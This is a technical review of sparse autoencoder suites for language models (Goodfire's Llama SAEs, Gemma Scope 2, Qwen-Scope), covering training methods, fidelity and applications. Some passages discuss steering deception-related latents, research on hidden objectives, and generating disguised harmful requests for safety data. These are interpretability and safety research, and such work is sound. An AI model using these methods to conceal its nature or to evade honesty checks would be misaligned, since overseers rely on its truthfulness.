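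Even then, a second group would need each latent's maximum activation. It could estimate this by running LMSYS-Chat-1M through the model, but a larger sample tends to give a higher maximum. If Goodfire had recorded a maximum of 5 and the second group found 8, a strength of −0.6 would become −4.8 instead of −3.

The labels matter for the conclusion as well as the search. The latent with the largest effect, which took the rate from 100% at −0.6 to 0% at +0.6, is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". It may concern being an AI as much as deception, and could affect answers about consciousness for that reason.

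Berg and colleagues offer separate evidence that the latents concern honesty. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 44% of the time when the latents were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. They compare the two steered conditions only with each other, so an unsteered run would be needed to tell whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. Their controls varied the prompt and the subject but included no random latents.

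A looser replication is therefore more promising than an exact one. A group could run honest and deceptive texts through the model, choose the latents that best separate them, and steer each over a range of strengths. If most had the reported effect, the finding would rest on more than six labels. If they didn't, the group could not tell whether the original result was fragile or the new test had used different latents or the wrong scale.

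### Choosing between an interface and a download

A hosted interface is most useful for models of this size. At 16-bit precision, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, so running it takes at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs and usually more. The SAE adds only 4.3 gigabytes. Few academic groups have that hardware free for casual exploration, and a smaller model is not always a substitute. Researchers have used Llama 3.3 70B to study hidden objectives, for example in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*. With Ember, a student with a laptop could search the labels, try twenty latents in an afternoon and rule out ideas that didn't work.

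Rerunning a finished experiment takes much less computing than exploring. The steering work by Berg and colleagues comes to roughly 3,000 short trials, which a few rented GPUs could handle. A researcher can therefore reasonably explore through an interface and run the final experiments from the weights, but should first check that the weights are available and belong to the same SAE the interface uses.

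Published weights also let someone else replace a service that closes. In late 2025, before Goodfire's notice, Neuronpedia began hosting the 70B SAE with its own automatic labels and example texts, and it added steering on 22 November. The SAE was still online there in July 2026. For a study done with Ember, however, this is only a partial replacement, because the new labels don't match Goodfire's word for word and a steering strength of −0.6 may not mean the same thing on both sites. The example texts come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens would have one example or none. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, users can steer only models for which the site currently runs inference, so this service could end as well.

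Users of a hosted SAE can protect their results while the service is still running by saving the name of the weights file, the index of every latent they use, and the type and strength of each edit, with the strength in raw activation units. Labels are also worth saving in bulk. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* documents a function that returned the details of latents from a list of index numbers, so Ember's users could have collected the labels before the service closed. Users can also save the activations of a few latents on a short test text. If the downloaded SAE gives the same values, apart from small rounding differences, the indices and the scale are right.

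## Gemma Scope 2: all sizes of Gemma 3

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of downloadable dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's release page, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

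### What the release contains

The first suite covered only three layers of its largest model, Gemma 2 27B. The new one has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list the following for each size:

| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | All | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at three sites | Four | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 10, 50, 150 |
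| Transcoders | All | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | Four | 16,384 to 262,144 | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four, jointly | 65,536 to 1,048,576 | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | All, jointly | 262,144 and 524,288 | 50, 150 |

The four layers lie at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. Only residual-stream SAEs come in the largest width, 1,048,576 latents. A residual-stream vector in the 27B model has 5,376 entries, so an SAE of this width has about 11.3 billion parameters and takes up 45 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

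Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,144 latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. These exist only for the four chosen layers, so a study of every layer has to use a sparser or denser setting. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines every layer of the 27B model using SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses all three sparsity levels but notes that some layers are missing at the medium level.

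Users should check a few details before downloading. The files have labels such as "small" and "medium", and the exact L0 is in each SAE's configuration file. The top L0 band starts at 90 in the announcement but at 60 on the download page for the 4B chat model, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*. The sample code on that page specifies layer 12, but the folder it loads from contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The page also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although DeepMind trained those only for the two smallest sizes.

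McDougall and colleagues kept the CC-BY-4.0 licence for the weights and most of the 2024 training method, including JumpReLU and the use of text from the language model's pretraining distribution. Most of their changes address known faults in the first suite.

### Setting the sparsity in advance

In the first Gemma Scope, training charged a fixed price λ for each active latent, and the team found out the L0 only afterwards. The new penalty has a target L*:

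L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

Suppose the target L0 is 50. With 60 latents active, the penalty is 4λ and its slope is 0.8λ per latent, so training tends to switch some off. With 40 active, the slope is −0.8λ, so training tends to switch more on. Under the old penalty, the slope was λ at every L0.

McDougall and colleagues say that the factor 2 / L* makes the slope roughly match the old one when L0 is twice the target, but their formula doesn't quite do this. With 100 latents active, both penalties are 100λ, but the new one has a slope of 4λ. The formula as printed also applies to each token separately, which would discourage the number of active latents from varying between tokens. They may have used the average over a batch, since they describe L* as a target for the expected sparsity.

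### Latents that fire too often

A few latents in the first Gemma Scope suite fired on more than 10% of all tokens and were hard to interpret. JumpReLU training already estimates how L0 changes when a threshold moves, and a latent's firing frequency is its contribution to the average L0. Training can therefore use the same estimate to add a second penalty on latents that fire too often. With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues found no latents above 10% in a test on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

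The model may still represent whatever those latents captured. The information may now be spread over several rarer latents or have moved into the reconstruction error.

The team's interpretability test offers some support for the penalty. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages where it fires and passages where it doesn't, then used the explanation to pick out passages where the latent fires. In residual-stream SAEs at four layers of the 1B base model, latents that fire less often scored slightly higher. As width and L0 increased, fidelity improved and scores stayed about the same. This time, no human raters checked the automatic scores.

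### Matryoshka training

When a wider SAE splits a general latent into specialised ones, the general latent sometimes remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, a fault called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because that name had its own latent, so anyone using the general latent to find female characters would miss Lily.

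Sparsity rewards this. Suppose "female" and "Lily" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector on the name is their sum. The SAE can fire both latents, or it can use only the "Lily" latent and make its direction the sum of the two:

| | Error with all latents | Error with the general latent only | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only "Lily" fires | 0 | 2 | 1 |

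An ordinary SAE has no use for the middle column, so it prefers the second row, which saves one active latent.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the middle column into the loss. It chooses a series of sizes and requires the first m latents to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest, for every size m in the series:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the general latent is among the first m and the "Lily" latent isn't, absorption now increases the error by 1. That is far more than it saves at any usual sparsity penalty, so both latents fire. Early latents come to stand for general concepts, and later ones add detail.

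Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. They measured absorption as how often a latent for a word's first letter failed to fire because a latent for the particular word fired instead. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

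Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the language model's loss was about the same with either SAE, so the lost variance seems to have had little effect on its predictions.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind says on the release page that Matryoshka training resolves certain flaws in the first suite. But McDougall and colleagues don't report absorption rates, and they list the training's effect on feature splitting as an open question. They do show that low-numbered latents in the 1B model tend to fire more often, as one would expect if these latents represent broader concepts. Users looking for a general concept could therefore start with the low-numbered latents.

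### Repeated runs and chat models

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every sparsity level. Users could not test this with the files from the first Gemma Scope, because every SAE had started from the same random seed.

Gemma Scope 2 includes extra training seeds for one combination of width and L0 in the dictionaries for the four chosen layers, and likewise for the cross-layer transcoders. A researcher who finds a latent in one of these runs can look for its counterpart in another without training anything. We don't know whether latents at other widths would recur, and it would be risky to assume so because wider SAEs have been less repeatable in earlier comparisons.

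The first suite also had only six SAEs for chat models, none of them trained on real conversations. Gemma Scope 2 has a chat counterpart for every base-model dictionary. To make these, McDougall and colleagues had the chat models answer prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then continued training the base-model dictionaries on the resulting conversations.

Each chat dictionary starts from a base one, so latent 500 in one should usually correspond to latent 500 in the other, and researchers can look for latents that changed. But because the resemblance is partly inherited, it is weak evidence that the two models share features. Researchers studying this question would also want a chat dictionary trained from scratch. Outsiders could train one on similar data, since the prompts are public and anyone can have Gemma 3 answer them, but they can't obtain the pretraining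 text.

### Skip transcoders

In the first Gemma Scope suite, transcoders raised the language model's loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did. One likely reason is that an MLP block applies some simple linear operations to its whole input, such as rotating or rescaling it. A transcoder with 32 active latents can only add 32 directions to its bias, so it poorly approximates an operation that affects thousands of directions.

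Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which handles the linear part separately:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip acts on the whole input and has no sparsity constraint, so the latents can specialise in what a linear map can't compute. McDougall and colleagues credit the approach to Dunefsky and colleagues.

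Paulo and colleagues measured how much the language model's loss rose when each kind of dictionary, with K = 32, replaced an MLP block's output:

| Model | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | Not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | Not tested | 0.53% |

On Pythia, plain transcoders again did worse than SAEs, but skip transcoders did better. Their latents were also easier to explain. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model given a latent's explanation could tell whether the latent fired on a passage 79.6% of the time for skip transcoders and 75.8% for SAEs. Skip transcoders did no better than SAEs on absorption, but Matryoshka training can address that separately, and DeepMind used both techniques.

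McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the FVU of their transcoders at a given L0, and Google DeepMind calls them "strictly beneficial" in the announcement. The suite includes transcoders with and without them. However, W_skip has no labels, so a circuit may run partly through a matrix that nobody has explained. In the 4B model, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, W_skip contains about 6.6 million numbers. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to later work.

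### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A concept often stays in the residual stream for many layers. SAEs trained on one layer at a time represent it with a new latent in each layer, so circuit diagrams fill up with latents that only pass the concept along. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit with three concepts that would need 13 latents in separate SAEs but could need only three in a crosscoder, a dictionary that spans several layers.

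A latent in the original crosscoder reads from all the layers at once. In Gemma Scope 2, each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so it can't use information from layers that the model has yet to compute. If x_m is the residual stream at layer m, then

f_m = σ(W_enc,m x_m + b_enc,m)

x̂_l = Σ_{m≤l} W_{m→l} f_m + b_l

Here f_m contains the activations of all latents that read at layer m, and W_{m→l} contains their decoder directions for layer l. A latent can have a different direction at each layer. This matters because Lindsey and colleagues found that directions usually drifted from layer to layer, even for latents that stayed strong.

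A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same structure, but it predicts what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream:

ŷ_l = Σ_{m≤l} W_{m→l} f_m + b_l

where x_m is now the input to the MLP block at layer m and ŷ_l approximates the output of the block at layer l. A skip version adds W_skip,l x_l, which links a block's input only to the same block's output. With a CLT, a researcher can replace every MLP block in the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this in an 18-layer model at Anthropic, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but not very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

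The problem is cost. The formula needs a decoder matrix for every pair of layers with m ≤ l, which makes L(L + 1) / 2 matrices for L layers. With 16,384 latents per layer, the numbers would be:

| Model | Layers | Decoder matrices | Decoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 171 | 1.8 billion |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 351 | 6.6 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 1,953 | 172 billion |

A crosscoder on four layers needs only 10 matrices. This is probably why the suite has crosscoders for every model size but cross-layer transcoders for only two.

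Multiplying every latent by every decoder matrix during training would also make computing time grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues instead looked up only the decoder directions of the active latents. If the total number of active latents is fixed, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the work, because each latent writes to twice as many layers. The parameters still take up memory, so the team split them across many chips. The appendix to their report is inconsistent about whether the multi-layer dictionaries were trained with BatchTopK or JumpReLU, but all the released files use JumpReLU.

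### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

To save more time, McDougall and colleagues built each multi-layer dictionary from finished single-layer ones. Matryoshka training helps because the first latents in each dictionary reconstruct best without the rest. Simply joining these first latents from every layer produced many duplicates, because the same general concepts recurred across layers.

They therefore worked through the layers in order. For each latent they chose, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. For example, if a latent at layer 7 of the 1B model represented French text, its likely counterparts at layers 13, 17 and 22 would be excluded, leaving room for other concepts. The combined dictionary starts with more active latents than the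 team wanted, so training begins with a high target L0 and lowers it over 50,000 steps.

In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents approximate what a crosscoder needs to learn well. However, training may also have settled on a solution close to where it started. Training a crosscoder from random weights would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, a match between a crosscoder latent and a single-layer latent in this suite is poor evidence that the same feature was learned independently in both.

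*fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, each latent's activation depends on only one or two layers on average, although its decoder directions are spread across many. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoder latents read from a single layer by design, so their decoders alone can't show that the model represents the same feature across layers.

### Are shorter circuits better?

The main argument for CLTs is that they give simpler circuits. To test this, McDougall and colleagues made attribution graphs, which show the latents that contributed to a prediction and the links between them. They ranked the latents by influence on the prediction and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both.

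The published comparison uses one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", which the 1B chat model has to continue by completing the abbreviation. The team says its graphs generally agreed with Anthropic's earlier finding that CLTs produce sparser graphs, but it plots results for no other prompt. The advantage could easily be larger or smaller for arithmetic or a long conversation.

A small graph can also be wrong. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. A CLT latent for A can write directly to the later layer, so the graph may link A directly to C and omit B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because it uses fewer latents. It also gives preliminary evidence that CLTs and single-layer transcoders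 sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

So counting nodes favours CLTs even if they describe the model incorrectly. Users of the 270M and 1B models can at least compare CLT graphs with single-layer transcoder graphs, then steer the latents where the two differ. The larger models have only single-layer transcoders.

### End-to-end finetuning

Most of the suite's training rewards accurate reconstruction, even of parts of the activation vector that have no effect on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warned that SAEs may therefore learn more about the structure of the data than about what the network computes. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the running model and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same. To do this,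 they minimised the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the reconstruction, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Doing this throughout training takes a lot of compute, since every step runs the language model twice and then backpropagates through it. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that doing it for only the last 25 million tokens was enough. This short finetuning reduced the SAEs' delta loss by 20% to 50%, though results on other tests, such as removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, were mixed.

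McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of their dictionaries this way, without listing which ones. The loss is

L = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

where MSE is the reconstruction error. The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. Leaving it out, α × KL is exactly the MSE, so

L = (MSE + β MSE) / (1 + β) = MSE

whatever the value of β. For example, if the MSE is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.002, then α is 100. With β = 3, the loss is (0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.2. If the KL divergence then halves while the MSE stays the same, α doubles and the loss is still 0.2. Anyone who finetunes a dictionary with this method has to track the KL divergence separately, because a flat loss curve may conceal a large improvement.

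The loss still trains the SAE to preserve predictions because the optimiser treats α as a constant when it calculates the gradient:

gradient of L = (gradient of MSE + αβ × gradient of KL) / (1 + β)

If α were also differentiated, the KL terms would cancel, leaving only ordinary training. With α fixed, β sets how much each goal counts. In the example, a 1% cut in the MSE is 0.002, which counts for 0.0005 at a weight of 1/4. A 1% cut in the KL divergence is only 0.00002, but its weight is 100 × 3 / 4 = 75, so it counts for 0.0015, three times as much. Karvonen used β = 1, which gives equal percentage improvements equal weight.

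Keeping the loss at the size of the MSE means the team doesn't have to find new settings for each dictionary. Karvonen found that the MSE could be from 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so with a fixed α, the balance between the loss and the sparsity penalty would shift whenever finetuning began.

### Why DeepMind released the suite

The team had moved on from basic research on SAEs before the release. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind explained the decision after SAEs did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained directly on activations) at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In the announcement, Google DeepMind repeats that this research is no longer a priority but hopes others will still find the suite useful.

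The two positions are compatible, because developing better SAEs is a different job from supplying trained ones to people who can't afford to train their own. McDougall and colleagues say that the quality of research done with the first suite encouraged them to make a second. They are less interested in new SAE designs than in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour in models. This is also why they emphasise chat models and sizes up to 27B. Jailbreaks, refusals and unfaithful reasoning are easier to study in capable models that hold conversations.

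Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines. A comparison of that kind had led the team to change its priorities.

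## Qwen-Scope: a developer's suite aimed at model development

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026 (GMT8 Press, 2026). The team tried several practical uses for its SAEs and published the results alongside them, whereas Google DeepMind left it to outside researchers to find such uses for Gemma Scope 2. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Qwen-Scope* that SAEs should help developers control, check and improve a model as well as describe it.

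### What the suite contains

| Model | Type | Layers | Vector length | Width and K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base | Dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B base | Dense | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | Dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B base | Dense | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B instruction-tuned | Dense | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 with K = 50 or 100 |
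| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | Mixture of experts | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 with K = 50; 131,072 with K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | Mixture of experts | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 with K = 50; 131,072 with K = 100 |

Each model has two groups of SAEs, with one SAE per layer in each group. Together, the 14 groups contain 544 SAEs and about 37 million latents. All are TopK SAEs on the residual stream. The suite has no transcoders and no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs, so it is less suited to tracing circuits than Gemma Scope 2.

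The last two models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE model replaces the single MLP block in each layer of a dense model with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B means the model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on any one token. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Goodfire's Llama SAEs were all trained on dense models, though Goodfire also released SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, an MoE model, in 2025.

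A residual-stream SAE works on an MoE model without changes, because the experts all add their output to the same residual stream. It is also small for the size of the model, because the activation vectors of Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 entries, the same number as those of Qwen3-1.7B. An SAE with 131,072 latents therefore has about 537 million parameters and takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, or 103 gigabytes for all 48 layers. However, the SAE doesn't show which experts produced the information its latents represent. To link latents to experts, a researcher has to record the router's choices on the same tokens and compare them with the latents' activations.

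Deng and colleagues made the wider MoE dictionaries to capture finer detail, but they don't compare them with the narrow ones. Users will also find it hard to compare them fairly, because K changes along with the width. For the dense models only K changes, so users can check whether a result depends on sparsity.

The overview in *Qwen-Scope* numbers layers from 1, but the file names start at 0, so when Deng and colleagues mention "layer 30" in an experiment, they could mean either layer29.sae.pt or layer30.sae.pt.

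### Training and missing measurements

The team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the corresponding models' pretraining data, according to Alibaba Cloud's announcement. Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 16 times as many. As with Gemma Scope, the data is private, so outsiders can't rebuild the SAEs.

Deng and colleagues report that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents, which they credit to the extra loss term from OpenAI's GPT-4 work. They give no FVU, delta loss or interpretability score for any of the 544 SAEs. Small releases sometimes include such measurements. The download page for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, a single SAE for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, lists an explained variance of about 0.77 and two scores for automatic explanations, 0.725 and 0.799. This SAE has the same width and K as one of Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the 8B base model, so the two would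 be easy to compare.

Deng and colleagues excluded activation vectors with extreme norms from SAE training. These came mostly from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, often from the first token of a text. Fidelity measurements that include such vectors need care, because the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. A Gemma Scope SAE activates thousands of latents on the start marker, so the user can see that something is wrong, but a TopK SAE always keeps K latents, so the count looks normal.

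These long vectors can also make a bad SAE look good. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that they can put almost all the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs nearly perfectly. If w is the share of the variance along that direction, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

When the main direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE can have a total FVU of 0.002 and still have an FVU of 0.2 for everything else. An SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on the older Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

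Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. It reduced w from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B w was still 99.7%. Deng and colleagues therefore seem right to filter vectors by length wherever they occur. But they don't give the cutoff, so two groups testing the same Qwen-Scope SAE could choose different ones and get different scores.

Delisle and Tan also found that the latents whose removal did the most harm were often the least repeatable. In TopK SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 had a match in another run. When they removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share rose to at least 73% in all the affected models. The length filter may have protected Qwen-Scope from the same problem. The files include only one run per setting, so nobody can test this directly from them, but users of the dense models could look for a latent's counterpart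 in the SAE with the other K.

There is little outside evidence on fidelity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the SAE for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version and found an average explained variance of only 0.50 over 549 questions. According to Qwen's model card, using base-model SAEs on models with further training is reasonable in most situations, but this result suggests testing fidelity first. The study does not report a figure for the base model, so some of the error may come from the SAE itself rather than from the change of model.

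An earlier check in the same study scored 0.82 even though it used activations from four layers too early, so a high score doesn't prove that the activations come from the right layer. The study relies more on an intervention at the correct layer, which flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested.

### Conditions of use

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope have standard licences that permit commercial use and modification. Qwen's model card for an MoE dictionary lists the licence as "other", under the name "qwen", and includes restrictions that also appear in *Qwen-Scope*. Users may not interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. They also may not produce or spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules loses authorisation automatically, and the project owner decides what the rules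 mean.

Read strictly, the first restriction would forbid a company from using the SAEs to change how its product behaves, even though Deng and colleagues present the suite as a tool for developing models. The second leaves it unclear whether some safety research is allowed, such as steering a model towards abusive text to test a filter. A team that needs clear terms would be safer using Gemma Scope 2 or asking Qwen first.

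### Finding redundant benchmarks

Developers test each new version of a model on many benchmarks, some of which contain thousands of similar questions. Deng and colleagues wanted to find out how many questions they could skip without first testing a whole set of models. They run each question through one model and note which latents are active on the last token. If a few questions activate most of the latents that the full benchmark does, the rest are probably redundant. Their score is

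redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different latents that the whole benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of those latents that n random questions activate.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, which activate latents {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. One question covers 2/3 of the latents, two cover 8/9 on average, and three cover all of them, so the score is (0.67 + 0.89 + 1) / 3 = 0.85. If the questions activated {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, the score would be (0.33 + 0.67 + 1) / 6 = 0.33.

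To test the latent score, the team took 26 pretraining checkpoints and measured how well random subsets of each benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the latent score. That is a strong result for a method that needs only one model, but the checkpoints differed only in training steps and data mixture, and models from different developers might rank differently.

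The obvious baseline is the number of questions, which might predict much of the result on its own. As a benchmark grows, new questions activate fewer and fewer new latents, so N rises faster than F and the score tends to rise. A larger benchmark also needs a smaller share of its questions to rank models reliably. Deng and colleagues mention two exceptions. GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 questions, and SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. They don't report the correlation for size alone, or for a simple text measure such as the number of different words.

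Deng and colleagues also compare the latents that different benchmarks activate. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. They conclude that a test suite that includes MATH can safely drop GSM8K. But the two percentages imply that MATH activates about 6.3 times as many latents as GSM8K, and a large set will cover part of a small one whatever its subject. MATH also fails to activate 37% of GSM8K's latents.

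Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, latent overlap correlated at 0.68 with similarity in the models' scores. The correlation rose to 0.76 after the team corrected for general ability using scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. This is fair evidence that overlap is informative about how similar benchmark scores are, but before dropping a benchmark, a developer should check that the models rank the same without it.

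### Detecting toxic text

For toxicity, Deng and colleagues turned a few latents directly into a classifier. They used 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, with 4,000 for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic. For each latent they calculated

difference = share of toxic texts where it fires − share of clean texts where it fires

and kept the 1, 2, 5 or 10 latents with the largest difference in a layer. The classifier calls a text toxic if any of them fires on any token. It has no weights to train, and a user can trace every decision to a particular latent and token.

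On English text, the best layers of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 above 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The classifier does far better than labelling every text toxic, which would give an F1 of 0.67 on this test. Using more than a few latents helped little, because extra latents can add false alarms as well as catch more toxic texts. Suppose one latent catches 425 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flags 25 clean ones, for an F1 of 0.895. If a second latent catches 15 more toxic texts but wrongly flags 20 more clean ones, F1 falls to 0.893.

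Latents that the team chose on English text also worked well on Russian and French, but less well on Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly on Amharic. The team could usually find a good layer without the test texts by picking the layer where a single latent had the largest difference. Choosing latents with a tenth of the data kept 99% of the average performance.

Deng and colleagues cite this data efficiency as a reason to use SAE latents instead of training a classifier, but they trained no classifier for comparison. A linear probe on the same activations would need the same labelled texts and only one weight per vector entry. The comparison mattered because DeepMind's probes had already outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful intent. A list of offensive words would have been another useful baseline.

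The rule also wrongly flags more clean texts as they get longer. If a latent fires by mistake on one clean token in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the rule will flag about 10% of clean 100-token texts and 63% of clean 1,000-token texts. Checking long documents would require a threshold above zero.

### Reducing unwanted language switches

Multilingual models occasionally switch language mid-answer, for example from English to Chinese. Ordinary finetuning trains the model on good answers but never directly penalises a switch. Deng and colleagues found that the pre-activation of a Chinese-language latent rises over the tokens before a switch to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switches less frequent, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

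They then built this into finetuning. The loss is

L = prediction loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α)

where f_s(x) is the pre-activation of language latent s and α is its usual average on text in the language of the training example. Suppose the Chinese latent averages −1.5 on English text and rises to 0.5 on some English token. The penalty is then 2 for that token. Because the formula uses pre-activations, training can push the latent down before it is strong enough to be among the top K.

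After training on 210,000 examples, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese was:

| Model | Ordinary finetuning | Plus reinforcement learning | Plus an alternative penalty | Plus the latent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

The method clearly helps the smaller model, but on the larger one it barely beats the alternatives for Chinese. It did better on the larger model for Korean, where the rate fell from 0.43% to 0.07%, compared with 0.22% for reinforcement learning and 0.23% for the alternative penalty. Some of the percentage reductions that Deng and colleagues print for reinforcement learning don't match the rates next to them, so the rates are safer to use. In a second setting with 110,000 examples, scores on general benchmarks ranged from 2.9 points below ordinary finetuning to 2.4 points above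 it.

These comparisons are better than those in the toxicity test, but they don't show whether the SAE matters. The loss would work with any direction that represents Chinese. The simplest one is the average activation on Chinese text minus the average on other text. Computing it requires no SAE, and the team did not report trying it.

### Choosing safety data

Safety training has to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. Deng and colleagues used latents to find subjects that their training examples missed. One language model explained each latent in an SAE for Qwen3-8B, and another scored how relevant the latent was to safety. The team then identified relevant latents that never fired on the existing examples. A language model used the explanations of these latents to write new requests, some direct and some disguised, with suitable answers.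 The team kept a new example only if the intended latent fired.

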